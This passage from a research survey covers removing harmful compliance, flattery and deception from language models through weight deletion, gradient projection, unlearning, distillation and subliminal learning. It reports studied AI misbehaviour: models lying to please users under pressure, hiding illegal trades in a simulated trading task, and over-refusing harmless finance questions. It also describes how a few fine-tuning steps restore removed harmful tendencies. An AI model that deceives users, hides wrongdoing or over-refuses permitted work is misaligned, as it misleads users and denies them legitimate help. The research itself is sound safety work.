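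Some of these weights may also be necessary for ordinary tasks. The researchers therefore scored all the weights again on harmless instructions, ignoring the sign, and removed the most important ones from the list. They set the remaining weights on the list to zero. These made up 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

A classifier rated the answers from 0 (a refusal or nothing harmful) to 1 (full and specific help). When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, deleting the weights cut the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to 0.00 in Qwen 14B. On a separate set of requests, a stronger attack that also disabled refusals still produced an average score of 0.35 in the edited Llama, compared with 0.67 in the original. Under this attack, the edited models often wrote repetitive or incoherent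 text, so the deletion had done more than strengthen refusals.

General abilities declined little, though instruction following declined more than the others. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 68 to 64 percent in Llama and from 69 to 65 percent in Qwen 14B. But the models also became too cautious. Llama refused 70.1 percent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3 percent. Qwen 14B still answered most of them, but apologized first 73 percent of the time.

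The deleted weights contributed to several kinds of harmful output. For example, deleting weights that the researchers found using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Emergent misalignment depended on other weights, since deleting the weights that produced harmful answers reduced it only occasionally.

Three controls support the claim that these weights are special:

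- Deleting random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed almost nothing.
- Deleting the next weights on the list reduced harmful answers less.
- When the researchers used the same method to target factual knowledge, harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy, so the method can't isolate just any ability.

Factual recall is much broader than compliance with harmful requests, however. A closer comparison would be a narrow, harmless habit.

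The knowledge behind the harmful answers survived the deletion. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to give such answers, and that is too few examples to have taught them what to say in response to other requests. Recovery was incomplete, because some answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable detail. The edited models could also still explain why a request was harmful, though the researchers had to supply the first words of the response to get past a refusal.

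### Whether alignment training creates the separation

Orgad and colleagues repeated the experiment on checkpoints from each stage of OLMo 3 7B's training. The table gives the largest percentage reduction in the harmfulness score they achieved while losing no more than 5 percentage points on TriviaQA. They disabled refusals only in the post-trained checkpoints.

| Training stage | With the answer's opening supplied | With refusals also disabled |
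|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1 | – |
| Midtraining | 46.4 | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.4 | – |
| SFT | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| RL | 99.1 | 72.8 |

After SFT, much of the reduction in harmful answers came from stronger refusals. The researchers could remove most harmful answers without relying on refusals, but only from DPO onward.

Other models mostly fit this pattern. The reduction was 47.5 percent in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 92.2 percent in the post-trained version. Mistral 7B Instruct, whose developers gave it no explicit safety training, showed a reduction of only 12.2 percent with refusals disabled. The Qwen base models are an exception, with reductions of more than 93 percent, but they already refused or cautioned against 40 to 48 percent of the requests. Orgad and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included examples of such refusals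 and warnings.

Alignment training therefore seems to create the separation that makes the deletion possible. One plausible reason is that pretraining does little to make a model treat a recipe for poison differently from a recipe for soup, so the base model uses the same weights for both. Training it to refuse one and not the other requires it to distinguish them. If so, a developer can't skip alignment training and cleanly remove harmful compliance from the base model instead. But the later checkpoints had also received more training of every kind, and separation increased with model size too. Nobody has yet trained two otherwise identical models with and without safety data to isolate the cause.

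### Directions shared by helpful and harmful training

Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weight changes, or updates, that different kinds of training make in five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The alignment update is the difference in weights between a developer's post-trained model and its base model. They produced a useful update by fine-tuning the post-trained model on 20,000 mathematics problems, and a harmful update by fine-tuning it on 4,000 harmful answers.

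They split each update into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the update each one accounts for. They kept the fewest directions that together made up a chosen share of its squared size. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ directions kept from two updates, their subspace overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For two single directions, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them, or 0.5 at 45 degrees. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, so with 400 directions out of 4,000, chance alone gives 0.1.

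If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, because they change safety in opposite ways. All the overlaps exceeded chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model.

Ponkshe and colleagues explain this by a model being more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Changes in the sensitive directions have a large effect on its output whatever the task, so training on mathematics and training on harmful answers both use them. To test this, they kept only the part of an update that lay along the main directions of the alignment update. For both useful and harmful updates, this preserved more of the effect than keeping a random part did. When they trained models on mathematics mixed with 20 percent harmful examples and removed the main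 alignment directions from the result, harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together.

However, the two effects were not equally strong in Llama 2 7B. Keeping a quarter of the directions preserved about 36 percent of the harmful update's effect, compared with 10 percent for random directions. For the useful update, the figures were about 40 and 30 percent. The main alignment directions may therefore matter more for harmfulness than for mathematics in that model, though they matter for both.

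### How both results can be true

Orgad and colleagues chose individual weights because harmless tasks did not depend on them. Ponkshe and colleagues instead compared the largest directions in whole updates, which a few tens of thousands of scattered weights would hardly affect. Two updates can therefore share nearly all their main directions and still differ in the weights that determine whether a model gives a harmful answer. Similarly, one direction in a model's activations can control refusal even though harmful and harmless prompts produce largely overlapping activations.

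The studies also set different standards. The deleted weights are necessary for most harmful answers, since few remain without them, but they are not sufficient, since the model stops working when only those weights are kept. An answer about making poison also needs grammar and chemistry, which the model uses for harmless answers too. Ponkshe and colleagues set a much stricter requirement, because they were looking for a subspace that contains what matters for safety and little else.

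How concentrated safety appears also depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safe version of Llama 2 7B on a new task, which raised its harmfulness score under four kinds of attack to 53.8. Freezing the 10 percent of weights most important for safety limited the score to 34.0, and freezing 50 percent limited it to 18.4. They then rewrote each weight matrix in new coordinates, based on the model's activations when it refuses harmful requests. Freezing 10 percent of these coordinates limited the score to 14.7.

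*Safety at One Shot* (2026) likewise reports that the gradients from different refusal examples point in nearly the same few directions. This is compatible with the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found, because a small subspace can matter for both safety and other things.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

A developer who can't find separate weights for a disposition can instead try to protect the directions that matter for capabilities. Elastic weight consolidation makes changes to important weights costly, whereas orthogonal gradient projection rules out changes in certain directions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, applied it to safety training. They computed gradients of the loss on small sets of general examples and turned them into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U. They then replaced each safety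 gradient g with

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg).

In an example model with two weights, the gradient of the general loss is (1, 0), so only the first weight affects general ability. The gradient of the safety loss is (−3, 4). With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step changes the weights by (0.3, −0.4). To a first approximation, this lowers the safety loss by 2.5 but raises the general loss by 0.3. Projection replaces the safety gradient with (0, 4), so the step becomes (0, −0.4). The safety loss now falls by 1.6 and the general loss stays the same.

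Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. The replay run also mixed in 10,000 general examples. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and higher scores in the table are better.

| Safety training | Resistance to jailbreaks | Toxic requests refused | SimpleQA | Instructions followed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.9 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
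| Ordinary | 99.9 | 59.4 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| With replay | 75.7 | 17.6 | 4.1 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| With projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 3.3 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

Projection preserved much of the model's ability to follow instructions, with a modest loss of safety. Replay preserved slightly more of that ability, but the model still answered toxic requests almost as often as before. In Qwen2.5 7B, projection raised the instruction-following score from 51.9 to 64.0 and slightly improved resistance to jailbreaks, though MMLU fell from 72.1 to 70.6.

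The paper summarizes its results with the average relative change over ten benchmarks, which overstates the advantage of projection. For Llama, this average rises from 19.7 percent with ordinary training to 33.0 percent with projection. The whole increase comes from SimpleQA, where a gain of three percentage points is large relative to the original score of 1.9 percent. Over the other nine benchmarks, the average is lower with projection than with ordinary training.

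The protected directions also go out of date as the weights change. In a DPO experiment with Qwen, recomputing them every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.35, while computing them only once gave 1.50, no better than DPO without projection. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) analyzes the reverse problem, in which harmless fine-tuning damages safety. It proves that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the loss bends training toward the sensitive directions even if the first step avoids them. Early in training, the distance moved along those directions grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time. Damage grows with the square of that distance, and so with t⁴, which means that doubling the training time could multiply the damage by 16.

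### A disposition inside the protected subspace

If the safety gradient in the two-weight example were (−3, 0), projection would reduce it to (0, 0), and training could not change the disposition. With a gradient of (−3, 0.1), each step would lower the safety loss by only 0.001, instead of 0.901 without projection. Sun and colleagues' proof that projection gives the best permitted step assumes that some of the gradient remains after projection.

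Reference examples that contain flattery can create this problem, as they can with elastic weight consolidation. If the examples are correct solutions that all begin by praising the user, a training step that makes praise less likely raises the loss on those openings. Projection then allows the step only if the loss on the remaining text falls by the same amount.

A stricter method leaves even less room. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, record the activations K that enter a weight matrix W while the model processes general tasks. They then restrict the update Δ so that ΔK = 0, which means that

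(W + Δ)K = WK.

The method also drops the KL anchor, because it would pull the model back toward an unsafe reference model. If every matrix met the constraint exactly, the model's output on the recorded text could not change, so any flattery in that output would remain. Refusals are easier to add under this constraint because harmful requests differ from the general tasks. Flattery is harder to remove because it can appear in the same answer that solves the problem. The developer can make it easier to remove by choosing reference examples that show the ability without the flattery.

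## Unlearning facts and unlearning tendencies

Unlearning is a method based on this choice of examples. The developer supplies a forget set of what the model should lose and a retain set of what it should keep. Researchers first developed unlearning to delete personal data on request without retraining a model from scratch. They have since applied it to hazardous knowledge and, more recently, to tendencies such as flattery and abuse.

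### An objective with two terms

In a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write a common form of the training objective as

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain,

where λ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain term is either ordinary SFT on the retain set or the KL divergence from the original model on that set. In the second form it is a KL anchor that applies only to chosen examples.

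The simplest forget term is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. It minimizes

L_GA = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set,

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. A log-probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps pushing after the answer has become very unlikely, and it can ruin the whole model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO to data that contain only rejected answers. It minimizes

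L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))),

where π_ref is the original model and σ is the S-shaped function from 0 to 1. If ρ is the ratio π/π_ref, the push on the log-probability is 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β) times that of gradient ascent. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth, and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. The push therefore fades as the model forgets.

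Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations instead of outputs. It trains the model to move its activations on the forget text toward one randomly chosen vector, which scrambles the input to later layers.

Ren and colleagues define the ideal result as a model retrained on everything except the forget set. This makes sense for a fact that appears in a few documents. It is much harder to apply to flattery, which appears throughout the pretraining text, because no developer could remove every flattering passage without changing much else.

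### Why unlearned facts return

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used RMU to remove knowledge tested by WMDP from Llama 3.1 8B. WMDP is a multiple-choice exam on hazardous subjects, where guessing scores about 25 percent. They then fine-tuned the model on 80 percent of the forgotten facts and tested it on the other 20 percent, chosen to overlap with the rest as little as possible. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

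| Subject | Original | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |

The model regained about 90 percent of its lost accuracy in computer security and 62 percent in biology, so much of the hazardous knowledge was still recoverable. Unlearning had also damaged ordinary knowledge, cutting the model's MMLU score from 65.1 percent to 52.8 percent in the computer security case and 45.5 percent in the biology case.

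*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports similar figures, with gains of 27 percentage points after relearning for RMU and 30 for a variant. Some other unlearned models regained little, but only because unlearning had already wrecked their general abilities. A weak attack can also make unlearning look robust. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), some models resisted an attacker who had only retain data, but recovered most of the forgotten material when the attacker also had forget data.

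Recovery doesn't require training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an attack by Łucki and colleagues that removes certain directions from an RMU model's activations. The directions come from the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on the forget set. Accuracy on hazardous biology returned to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. The attack removes the same directions for every question, so it is unlikely to be supplying the answers. Much as in spurious forgetting, a shift common to all the facts had hidden them.

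*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied unlearning in two-layer networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. Each network had learned to detect several logical clauses, such as four particular variables all being true. Gradient ascent made a network miss one clause but left its weights almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the other clauses alone brought the missing one back in 46 percent of runs. As the clause returned, the weights moved back almost exactly along the line on which unlearning had moved them.

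### Directions shared with harmless text

Facts that a developer wants to separate may share most of their representation. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) found that the gradient for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France had a cosine similarity of about 0.84 to the gradient for another country's capital, but only 0.07 to 0.10 to gradients for facts such as water containing hydrogen. A step that removes the fact about Paris therefore also damages the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

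To see how far this holds for hazardous knowledge, they ran Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous biology text and split its activations into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations varied along each. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36.4 percent of the variance on harmless biology text. In the models they examined, the top directions corresponded to common words such as "the" and broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", while directions far down the list responded to details, such as a laboratory method for one strain of virus.

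Unlearning methods concentrate their weight changes in the top directions. Among the directions analyzed, four standard methods put 33 to 41 percent of their changes into the top 50. When Sondej and colleagues simulated an attacker by fine-tuning on the forget data, 34 percent of the changes were also in the top 50. This makes unlearning damaging, because processing harmless text requires those directions, and easy to reverse, because any training on the same subject restores them.

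Xiao and colleagues reached the same diagnosis and derived a formula for it from a simplified, linear model of training. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change along a direction that the attacker has reversed is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. When the attacker has reversed 95 percent of the change along one direction, a direction with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 3 percent.

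Xiao and colleagues acted on this diagnosis by removing the top directions from RMU's loss, but this only reduced accuracy in computer security after relearning from 54.6 percent with ordinary RMU to 53.9 percent. Accuracy after relearning fell to 31.6 percent when they used another unlearning loss and also removed such directions from the gradients, using a technique that Sondej and Yang had developed earlier. The MMLU score stayed at 64.7 percent.

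### RepSelect on facts and on tendencies

RepSelect filters the gradient before using it to update the model's weights. It first trains a temporary adapter on the forget set, so that the model displays the unwanted behavior. It then adds up the gradient over the whole set, splits it into perpendicular components and weakens the 512 strongest. The filter acts on the rows and columns of the gradient, so in effect it divides each of these components by the square of its strength relative to the weakest of the 512. A component 50 times as strong as the weakest shrinks to 0.04 percent of its original size. RepSelect then applies the filtered gradient and discards the adapter.

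Sondej and colleagues tested three models on five forget sets. Three contained knowledge (hazardous biology, hazardous computer security and facts about famous people), and two contained tendencies (answers that encourage animal abuse, and sycophantic answers). They stopped each unlearning method once the model's KL divergence from the original on Wikipedia text passed 0.01. An attacker then fine-tuned the model for ten passes through similar examples. The researchers recorded the highest average probability per token that the model gave to forbidden answers it had not seen in the attack.

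In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five standard methods, with a median of 10 times. These ratios are large partly because the standard methods barely lowered the probability. The ratios also don't show the wide gap between the results for facts and those for tendencies. The table gives the probabilities in percent.

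| Model and target | Original | After RepSelect | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 16.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, animal abuse | 15.6 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, biology | 6.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, animal abuse | 12.8 | 9.0 | 18.3 |

For biology, most of the reduction survived the attack. For animal abuse, both models were more likely to give the forbidden answers after the attack than the original models had been before it. Compared with the original model after the same attack, which is a fairer baseline, RepSelect reduced the probability of forbidden answers by 77 percent for biology in Llama and by only about 13 percent for animal abuse.

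Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13 percent reduction per token compounds. Over 50 tokens, it leaves an answer with about 0.1 percent of its original probability, but only for that exact wording. A model can encourage cruelty in many wordings, so its overall rate of doing so may fall much less. For biology, the researchers also checked Llama's freely written answers. After the attack, these shared 16.9 percent of the reference answer's words, compared with 28.3 percent for the original model. They did not report this check for the tendencies.

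The standard methods failed in different ways on the two kinds of target. In Llama, they barely reduced the biology answers before reaching the limit on damage. They reduced the abusive answers about as much as RepSelect did, but a single pass of relearning reversed nearly all of that reduction.

The gap between facts and tendencies mostly disappears when an attacker can only write prompts. One such attack, for which the settings were tuned, put five examples of forbidden answers into the prompt. Llama then scored 0.1 percent on biology after RepSelect and 51.7 percent without unlearning. The probability of abusive answers was 1.3 percent after RepSelect and 20.0 percent without unlearning.

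Tendencies also need more preparation. Leaving out the temporary adapter made no difference for biology or computer security, because the models show that knowledge by default. For the two tendencies and the facts about famous people, leaving it out reduced the improvement by 14 to 66 percent. If a model already suppresses an abusive tendency, the unlearning method can do little until something brings the tendency out.

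More data would probably not close the gap. In a run without the adapter, RepSelect achieved more than half of its greatest reduction with ten examples of animal abuse, and using more than 90 brought no further gain.

The relearning test may explain part of the difference. Training a model on some facts about viruses doesn't teach it other facts about viruses, whereas training it on 371 abusive answers teaches it to be abusive in general. As with refusals, the quick return of a tendency therefore doesn't prove that it survived unlearning.

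In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report reducing a model's tendency to produce toxic text in a way that did resist relearning. They gave the model toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompts and trained a small classifier to tell the two apart from the activations at each token. They also trained the model to defeat the classifier, with a KL anchor on the harmless continuations. If the activations for both kinds of text become the same, they no longer carry the information the model needs to continue in a toxic way. In GPT-2 Small, the toxicity score on the forget examples fell to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO and 0.153 for RMU, and the method withstood fine-tuning on ten toxic examples better than the alternatives.

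This evidence comes from small models (GPT-2 and Gemma 2B). A model whose activations no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text may also be unable to recognize abuse, which a moderator or counselor needs to do. Sepahvand and colleagues measured general text prediction, which would barely change if the model lost that ability.

### Unlearning when a model deceives

Deception is a harder case because the model needs the information it misreports. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) defines a statement as deceptive when a model asserts something it does not hold to be true. Tang and Khanna aim to remove the link between a situation and the deception while keeping the knowledge.

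They used two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's answers (R1 below). They asked each question in a neutral version and a pressured version. The neutral version contained only the question. For example, a model asked which Australian town Japan bombed in February 1942 correctly answered Darwin. In the pressured version, the system prompt made pleasing the user the most important goal, the user suggested Sydney, and the model agreed. A smaller group of questions came from MASK, a benchmark in which the model plays a role with a motive to lie, such as a drug company's spokesperson.

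A question entered the forget set only if the model answered the neutral version truthfully and the pressured version deceptively. QwQ did this on 36.5 percent of the candidate flattery questions, and R1 on 17.6 percent. Each model's forget set therefore contains only questions that the model itself answered deceptively under pressure, and building it required no human labels.

NPO works poorly on such pairs because it makes the deceptive answer unlikely without specifying a replacement. In R1, it left deception at 25.0 percent. In QwQ, deception fell to 2.5 percent, but the model gave the right answer under pressure only 22.4 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent without pressure. In many replies, QwQ dropped the false claim but kept the flattery, telling users that their intuition was "so close to the truth".

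Tang and Khanna next trained the models to answer the pressured version of each question with the same reasoning and answer they had given to the neutral version. This reduced deception on new questions from 50.4 to 2.5 percent in R1 and from 66.6 to 0.7 percent in QwQ. Scores on MMLU and grade-school mathematics did not fall noticeably, so by the usual measures the models had lost the disposition without losing their capabilities.

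### Context blindness

In other tests, the models had started to ignore their system prompts, a loss that Tang and Khanna call context blindness. When asked to keep a secret, such as a surprise party, QwQ succeeded in 2 of 30 cases, down from 27. When told never to use commas, it complied 20 percent of the time, down from 100 percent.

The cause is the training answers, which the model wrote without seeing the pressure, so their reasoning never mentions it. Training a model to produce such reasoning under pressure teaches it to ignore the system prompt, including any legitimate instructions in it. MMLU and mathematics questions don't come with a system prompt, so testing on them doesn't reveal this damage.

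Tang and Khanna's solution, pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT), makes two changes. It keeps the honest answer and reasoning but adds a short opening to the reasoning, in which the model notes the instruction to agree, recognizes that agreeing with a falsehood would be dishonest, and resolves to work out the answer. It also adds a retain set of 390 harmless tasks that depend on the system prompt, such as following a format, playing a character or keeping a secret, with the original model's own responses as targets. The table shows the results for QwQ, in percent except for the secrets.

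| Training | Deception | Secrets kept, of 30 | System instructions followed | Reasoning mentions the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 27 | 94.2 | 99.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 18 | 96.6 | 99.9 |
| Neutral answers | 0.7 | 2 | 74.8 | 34 |
| With the added passage only | 0.7 | 9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| With the retain set only | 0.0 | 26 | 94.4 | 40 |
| PACT (both) | 1.0 | 28 | 93.6 | 99.4 |

Each change repairs a different part of the damage. The added passage restores the reasoning but little of the secret-keeping, since a model can notice a system prompt without obeying its legitimate parts. The retain set restores obedience, but the model still reasons as if nobody had put pressure on it, which would mislead anyone monitoring its reasoning. PACT cut R1's deception to 2.5 percent, and R1 kept 25 secrets, compared with 28 originally. After PACT, both models were as accurate under pressure as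 without it.

PACT did change one other habit, how often QwQ accepted a user's suggestion when it did not know the answer. It accepted correct suggestions 30 percent of the time, down from 82 percent, and false ones 4 percent of the time, down from 58 percent. A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell correct suggestions from false ones, so training it to resist one kind makes it resist the other.

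The headline figures mostly measure flattery that a system prompt had ordered, which is partly obedience and only partly the model's own tendency. Tang and Khanna tested for wider effects in models trained with the plain neutral answers. When no prompt told the models to please the user, the rate at which they gave in to a mistaken user fell from 16.9 to 3.9 percent in R1 and from 8.8 percent to zero in QwQ. Lying while playing a role fell only by about half, from 44 to 21 percent in QwQ. In a simulated trading job, the models hid illegal trades as readily as before. The figures come from single training runs, and a language model judged what counted as deception.

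### Ten steps back to deception

Someone with access to the weights can undo PACT quickly. Tang and Khanna fine-tuned the models for ten steps, with one deceptive answer per step. The questions in the first two rows of the table were not in the unlearning data. The table shows the percentage of questions for which an automatic check found the false claim in at least one of three answers, so its figures are somewhat higher than the judged rates above.

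| Model and attack | Original | After PACT | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, new questions | 71.1 | 2.9 | 71.8 |
| R1, new questions | 63.1 | 6.8 | 77.7 |
| QwQ, questions from the forget set | 71.1 | 2.9 | 59.3 |
| R1, questions from the forget set | 63.1 | 6.8 | 78.6 |

To check whether the models were relearning deception or learning it anew, the researchers gave the original models the same kind of training. Ten steps made these models give in on only 44 percent (QwQ) and 31 percent (R1) of the questions where they had at first resisted the user. Deception therefore returned faster than it spread to new cases, which suggests that unlearning had not fully removed it. The control is imperfect, because the questions where a model resists from the start may be those where it is hardest to sway.

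The models' activations support the same conclusion. After training on neutral answers, a probe could still distinguish pressured prompts from neutral ones with 93 to 99 percent accuracy. This is desirable because a model has to detect pressure to resist it. In an early layer, the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt had barely changed. In a late layer of QwQ, the average activation under pressure had moved from +176 to −171 along that direction. Training had evidently added an opposing shift near the output, which a few training steps can cancel.

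Harmless training did not have this effect. After 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, the models trained on neutral answers still made false claims only 2.2 and 5.8 percent of the time. Facts hidden by RMU can return after training on unrelated examples, but this depends on the unlearning method. RepSelect's removal of biology knowledge also withstood harmless training, with the answer probability rising only from 2.0 to 2.1 percent.

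Tang and Khanna tried to make the removal harder to reverse by simulating an attacker during training. At each training step, they moved a copy of the model 16 steps toward deception, then computed the update that would make that copy honest again. They tested this with neutral answers, not with PACT. After ten attack steps on questions from the forget set, the protection held false claims to 4.0 percent in QwQ and 10.7 percent in R1. After 25 steps, QwQ was back at 85.7 percent. Tripling the attacker's learning rate also defeated the protection.

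Hardening made context blindness worse. The hardened QwQ followed 70.6 percent of system instructions and mentioned the user in 7 percent of its reasoning, compared with 89.4 percent and 31 percent for a model trained on the same data without hardening. In R1, obedience fell from 64.2 to 45.0 percent, although the number of secrets kept rose from 5 to 12. A model can resist training to give in to pressure by ignoring the prompt that applies the pressure. It is unknown whether hardening would worsen context blindness less if it were combined with PACT.

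### Whether tendencies are harder to remove

Tendencies are easier to suppress than facts, but they also return more easily if someone retrains the model. Standard methods barely reduced knowledge of hazardous biology, but they reduced abusive answers with little effect on other text. PACT nearly eliminated instructed flattery with 500 examples. After retraining, however, RepSelect kept most of its gain on biology but little of its gain on animal abuse, and ten examples brought deception back.

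The likely reason is that a fact is information, while a tendency is a choice among things the model can still do. Someone who wants to restore a lost fact has to get it from another source. To make an honest model deceive, an attacker needs only a few examples of telling users what they want to hear instead of the truth, because the model still has the correct information, can still infer what the user wants to hear and can write either answer. A developer could block this by erasing one of those abilities, but an assistant needs all of them.

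Only Sondej and colleagues have compared unlearning facts with unlearning tendencies under the same attack, and they tested just two tendencies. Even so, a company that keeps its model's weights private and controls fine-tuning can get much of what it wants by suppressing a tendency, provided its tests would catch losses such as context blindness. If it publishes the weights, others can fine-tune the model, and no method tested so far has kept deception from returning for more than a few dozen training steps.

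## Training methods that try to pass on abilities without traits

Unlearning tries to remove a fact or tendency that a model already has, and a short fine-tuning run often brings it back. A developer can instead try to control what a model learns. One way is to train a new model on the outputs of one that no longer shows the unwanted behavior. Another is to change the training prompts so that the model learns one thing from the data and not another.

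### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make smaller and cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to avoid passing on whatever unwanted capabilities remain in a model's weights after unlearning.

The researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They wanted to remove Korean from the first model, so the second showed what perfect removal would look like. They trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero, then trained a randomly initialized student in the same way. All three models now behaved almost identically. But when the researchers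 fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. An experiment that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction gave the same result.

In practice, a developer has no perfect model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three standard unlearning methods to the original model and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned the removed ability more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The benefit was smaller when unlearning had produced a poor teacher.

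Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy, and with α = β = 1 it is a new network. A larger α made relearning slower, but the student then needed more distillation to recover its useful abilities. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computation. The method also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

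The savings were found in experiments with small models and artificial tasks. The Gemma 2 2B experiment used a mild setting (α = 0.25) and distilled on text amounting to 0.015 percent of the original pretraining data. The student relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score was 4.88 percent lower on average. Some other methods achieved a similar balance between slower relearning and MMLU performance.

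Lee and colleagues tested only capabilities, and the result may not carry over to dispositions. A new student can't inherit what remains hidden in its teacher's weights, which should help remove both capabilities and dispositions. But flattery, unlike Korean, takes only a few examples to learn, so even removing it completely might do little to slow relearning. The student also copies any flattery the teacher still shows, and it can acquire traits that never appear in the teacher's text.

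### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported this last effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to name owls as its favorite animal, although the data contained no words. Numbers from a misaligned teacher also made students misaligned. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for instance, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

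Cloud and colleagues explain this by shared initialization, meaning that the teacher and student start from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that training on owls changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its output on some unrelated prompt then changes by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one gradient step toward the teacher's output moves by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

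Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. To a first approximation, the student can't move away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, its answer to number prompts is w₁ + 2w₂, and its fondness for owls is w₁. Training on owls raises the teacher's w₁ by 0.1, so its answer to number prompts also rises by 0.1. A student with the same initial weights is then trained to match that answer, which moves its weights along the gradient, (1, 2), by (0.02, 0.04). Its fondness for owls rises by 0.02, a fifth of the teacher's increase, though it was trained only on numbers. In a student with different initial weights, w₁ might have a different function, so this argument gives no reason to expect a transfer.

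### Transfer between different models

The argument shows that a shared starting point is enough to produce the effect under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether it is necessary, using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, several of which differ only in their initial weights, their training data or the order of that data. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered number sequences, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the student favored the animal more than every control did, and the median gain in those runs, in percentage points.

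| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialization and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different size | 18 | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initialization and data | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

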